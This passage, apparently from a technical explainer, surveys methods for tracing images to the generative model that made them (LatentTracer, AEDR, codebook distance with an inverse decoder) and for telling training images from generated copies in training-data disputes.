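P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pixel pairs with grey levels i and j, and the sum covers all pairs of levels. H is 1 for a blank picture and smaller for a textured one. The threshold comes from the scores of 500 pictures that the model generated.

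In the comparisons below, half of the 1,000 pictures came from the inspected model and half from the other one:

| Inspected model | Other model | LatentTracer accuracy | AEDR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| SDXL | FLUX | 55.7% | 98.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX | 47.8% | 91.2% |
| FLUX | SDXL | 50.2% | 87.8% |

AEDR was also about 100 times as fast, because it needs no gradients. But for some models it is still too unreliable to support an accusation. The 87.8% in the last row means that AEDR correctly attributed 495 of FLUX's 500 pictures to FLUX, but also attributed 117 of SDXL's 500 pictures to FLUX.

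### Distance to the codebook

The auditor can use a tighter restriction with an autoregressive image model, because its decoder only receives vectors from the codebook. For example, a grid of 256 tokens drawn from a codebook of 1,024 entries holds 320 bytes of information. LatentTracer adjusts the vectors freely, which ignores this restriction. Zhao and colleagues (2026) use it by checking how close a picture's vectors are to codebook entries.

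For this, the auditor has to recover the vectors accurately, which the model's own encoder usually fails to do. Zhao and colleagues therefore train an inverse decoder. They generate up to 50,000 pictures with the model, keeping the grid of codebook vectors f behind each one. Starting from a copy of the encoder, which the formula below calls I, they adjust its weights to

minimize ‖ f − I(D(f)) ‖

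while the decoder D and the codebook stay fixed. For RAR, an autoregressive model trained on ImageNet, this took 32 hours on one graphics processor. The same inverse decoder then serves for every picture the auditor wants to check.

For a suspicious picture x, the first score is the codebook distance. The software computes the grid I(x), replaces each vector in it with the nearest codebook entry, and measures the change:

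codebook distance = ‖ I(x) − Q(I(x)) ‖

where Q makes the replacement. (For VAR, which adds up several grids, the joint search for tokens takes the place of this simple lookup.) If the model generated x and the inverse decoder were perfect, the distance would be zero.

The second score borrows AEDR's ratio, with the inverse decoder in place of the encoder. Writing R(x) = D(I(x)), it is

calibrated error = ‖ R(x) − x ‖ / ‖ R(R(x)) − R(x) ‖

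Zhao and colleagues multiply the two scores, and a low product points to the model. They tested this on 1,000 pictures from RAR and 1,000 photographs from ImageNet:

| Test | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|
| Error after one pass through the autoencoder | 3.8% |
| LatentTracer | 6.0% |
| AEDR's ratio | 29.5% |
| Both new scores, with the original encoder | 6.2% |
| Both new scores, with the inverse decoder | 100.0% |
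| Codebook distance alone, with the inverse decoder | 99.9% |
| Calibrated error alone, with the inverse decoder | 98.2% |
| The same error without calibration | 22.6% |

Most of the improvement depends on the inverse decoder, because the new scores do no better than LatentTracer with the original encoder. Calibration matters almost as much when the auditor uses only the reconstruction error. RAR was trained on ImageNet, but these photographs came from the part of ImageNet that its developers had held out.

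LatentTracer does work on another autoregressive model, LlamaGen, where it identified 93.5% of the model's images in the same kind of test. The new method identified all of them, and 99.9% when it used the original encoder.

The method did worst on Infinity, which builds high-resolution pictures scale by scale. Infinity's pictures were on average only 6% closer to the codebook than photographs were, while LlamaGen's were about 70% closer. Infinity's tokens consist of many separate bits, so its codebook is effectively huge, and most vectors probably have a close entry in it. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method detected 99.4% of Infinity's pictures when comparing them with ImageNet photographs, but 85.6% when comparing them with images from LAION, a large collection of web images. With LAION, detection fell to 15.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and to zero at 0.1%.

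With 1,000 photographs, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so a couple of unusual web images can ruin the result. The auditor still can't ignore such images, because the web contains many of them. At this setting, the method caught 99.9% of RAR's pictures when the other images came from ImageNet, but only 54.1% when they came from Taming.

Zhao and colleagues report the best combination of scores for each model. For Infinity, the 99.4% comes from the codebook distance alone. Multiplying that distance by the calibrated error, as they did for RAR, would have caught none of Infinity's pictures in the comparison with ImageNet, although it would have raised the figure for LAION to 98.2%. An auditor can't see the answers before choosing a combination, so should choose it using separate pictures.

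### Edited pictures

People crop, resize and compress pictures before posting them, after which the decoder can no longer reproduce them exactly. LatentTracer's accuracy in telling Stable Diffusion 2 images from version 1.5 images dropped from 98% to 89% after strong JPEG compression and to 81% after Wang and colleagues added visible noise.

The inverse decoder can learn to allow for such changes. Zhao and colleagues edited the generated pictures during training and had the inverse decoder recover the vectors behind the unedited versions. They then repeated the test of RAR against ImageNet with edited pictures, using only the codebook distance:

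| Edit | LatentTracer | Codebook distance | Codebook distance after training on edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 3.4% | 60.4% | 87.8% |
| Blur | 4.7% | 74.9% | 80.5% |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 4.8% | 91.7% | 96.1% |
| Contrast doubled | 3.0% | 45.7% | 91.1% |
| Shrunk to half size | 2.2% | 88.5% | 98.4% |

All the percentages are again TPRs at 1% FPR. The calibrated error gets worse with this training. If the inverse decoder recovers the original vectors from a blurred picture, the decoder turns them back into a sharp picture, which doesn't match the blurred one, so a successful inversion would give the auditor a large error.

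An attacker trying to hide a picture's origin can reduce detection further with less visible changes. Zhao and colleagues trained a second inverse decoder and used its gradients to push RAR's pictures away from the codebook. Changes of about two steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale cut the TPR to 0.3%, or to 49.3% if the auditor had trained on edited pictures. This attack requires access to the model, but anyone can download RAR.

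### What the trace identifies

These tests detect signs of a decoder, so they can't show what the main network did. Zhao and colleagues took pictures generated by RAR, then encoded and decoded them with Taming's autoencoder. The content was still RAR's, but the test now attributed the pictures to Taming because it detected only the last decoder used.

A real photograph can acquire the same trace. To test LatentTracer on different kinds of autoencoder, Wang and colleagues passed photographs through each one and treated the results as the model's own pictures. LatentTracer distinguished these from the untouched photographs with an accuracy above 97%. This is a sensible shortcut for testing a decoder, since each photograph and its reconstruction have nearly the same content and complexity. In an investigation, though, the trace could be misleading. If a journalist used a Stable Diffusion tool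 to remove a lamp post from a photograph, the tool might pass the whole photograph through the autoencoder, and the auditor might then conclude that Stable Diffusion had generated the scene.

Like other searches that bypass the main network, the tests show very little about what a generator learned. If developers replaced RAR's main network with an untrained one, the output would be meaningless but still in the decoder's range.

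Models that share an autoencoder have the same range, so the size of the error can't distinguish them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share one, and Wang and colleagues left such pairs out of their tests of LatentTracer. This is a serious gap in practice because many people publish fine-tuned versions of a model with the original autoencoder unchanged, and an auditor can trace a picture only to the family of models that share it.

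One experiment suggests that a trained inverse decoder can sometimes tell apart models that share an autoencoder. Zhao and colleagues took pairs of such LlamaGen models and trained the inverse decoder on pictures from only one model in each pair. It then separated the two models' pictures perfectly, even for subjects missing from its training. It may have become better at inverting the combinations of tokens that one model tends to produce. But they don't report whether the two models' pictures were the same size, and a difference in size could also explain the perfect score. They still recommend the method for identifying the autoencoder.

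These methods all require access to parts of the model. LatentTracer needs gradients through the decoder. AEDR only needs to run pictures through the encoder and decoder, which a company could allow without publishing any weights. The codebook test needs the encoder, decoder and codebook, along with thousands of generated pictures and their tokens. Anyone can run these tests on an open model, and the owner of a closed model can run them too, but an outsider usually can't use them to check whether a picture came from a closed commercial service.

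### Training image or generated copy

An auditor may also have to decide whether a model was trained on a picture or generated it. *MGI* (Zhao, Meintz and colleagues, 2026) calls this member-versus-generated inference. Membership tests usually don't account for it, because researchers develop them using only training and held-out photographs.

Many of these tests compare the probability of the picture with and without its label or prompt c:

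Δ = ln p(x | c) − ln p(x)

A training picture tends to score high because the model has learned to connect it with its label. But the model's own outputs also score high, because the software chose tokens to which the model gave high probability given the label. Guidance can increase the score further by favouring the tokens whose probability the label raises most.

ICAS, a membership test of this kind, ranked a generated picture above a training picture 99% of the time on RAR, for an AUC of 0.009. An auditor who knew this could reverse the ranking and separate the two groups very well. But on VAR the same score usually ranked training pictures higher, with an AUC of 0.970, so the auditor would have to check the direction of the ranking for each model.

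Zhao and colleagues propose a method in three stages:

1. Compute a score from the autoencoder and set aside the pictures that appear to be generated. For autoregressive models, the score is the codebook distance times AEDR's ratio. For diffusion models, it is the ratio alone.
2. Run an ordinary membership test, such as ICAS, on the remaining pictures.
3. If several models share the decoder, compare the probabilities that they give a generated picture, and attribute it to the model whose own fresh outputs have the most similar probabilities.

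The first two stages suffice when there is only one model to consider. The table shows TPRs at 1% FPR:

| Model | Training or generated: ICAS | Training or generated: new method | Training or held-out photograph: both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAR | 0.0% | 99.9% | 72.5% |
| VAR | 61.9% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| LlamaGen | 0.0% | 100.0% | 17.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, fine-tuned | 0.0% | 99.9% | 35.7% |

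The last column is the same for both methods because the new method's second stage is ICAS. The new method removes generated pictures almost perfectly, but it doesn't improve the auditor's ability to tell whether a model trained on a given photograph. It still misses more than four fifths of LlamaGen's training photographs.

Memorized pictures are a harder test, because the training picture and the generated one look almost the same. Zhao and colleagues found 169 training images that RAR-XXL, the largest version of RAR, reproduces with an SSCD score above 0.7. They then tried to tell the originals from the model's copies:

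| Score | AUC | TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0.618 | 3.0% |
| ICAS | 0.614 | 0.0% |
| PRADA, an attribution test based on probabilities | 0.579 | 0.0% |
| New method | 0.975 | 93.5% |

The improvement comes from the autoencoder score in the first stage. Each original has a copy with almost the same subject and composition, so differences in complexity can't explain much of the improvement. The originals are photographs that were compressed before they entered the training set, while the copies come straight from the decoder, which might make the two somewhat easier to separate. Compression is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the codebook distance still detected 91.7% of RAR's pictures after JPEG compression.

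The third stage deals with pictures that are both generated and part of a training set. People post generated pictures online, and developers collect them to train the next model. Zhao and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning each model on 5,000 of its own pictures. The old and new versions share a decoder, so the autoencoder score can't be used to distinguish their pictures. When the choice was between the new version's outputs and old outputs that it hadn't trained on, comparing probabilities under both versions identified 95.6% of the relevant pictures for RAR and 75.0% for VAR. The method was much less successful with Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it reached 56.0% at distinguishing the generated pictures used for fine-tuning from similar ones left out.

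### Disputes over training data

Suppose an artist accuses a developer of training a model on a picture, and a membership test gives the picture a high score. The developer could reply that the model generated the picture, which would explain the score equally well. An auditor should therefore rule out this explanation before relying on the test. A copy dated before the model's release rules it out more reliably than any score, because the model can't have generated a picture that already existed.

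Without such a record, the autoencoder test can help, but its errors carry over into the membership test. Someone could generate a picture, pass it through another model's autoencoder to replace the trace, and claim it as an original. The autoencoder test might then miss the picture, and the membership test might wrongly identify it as training data because the model assigns it such a high likelihood. Conversely, if the only surviving copy of an honest claimant's photograph has been through the model's autoencoder in an editing program, the auditor may dismiss it as generated even though the model trained on the original.

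The artist may have a picture that the model clearly generated and that closely resembles the original. A high membership score for this copy means little, since the model's own outputs tend to score high anyway. The resemblance is better evidence of memorization, provided that the prompt didn't describe the original in detail and nobody supplied the original to the search. In that case, the auditor should use the generated picture to show what the model can reproduce and run any membership test on the original.
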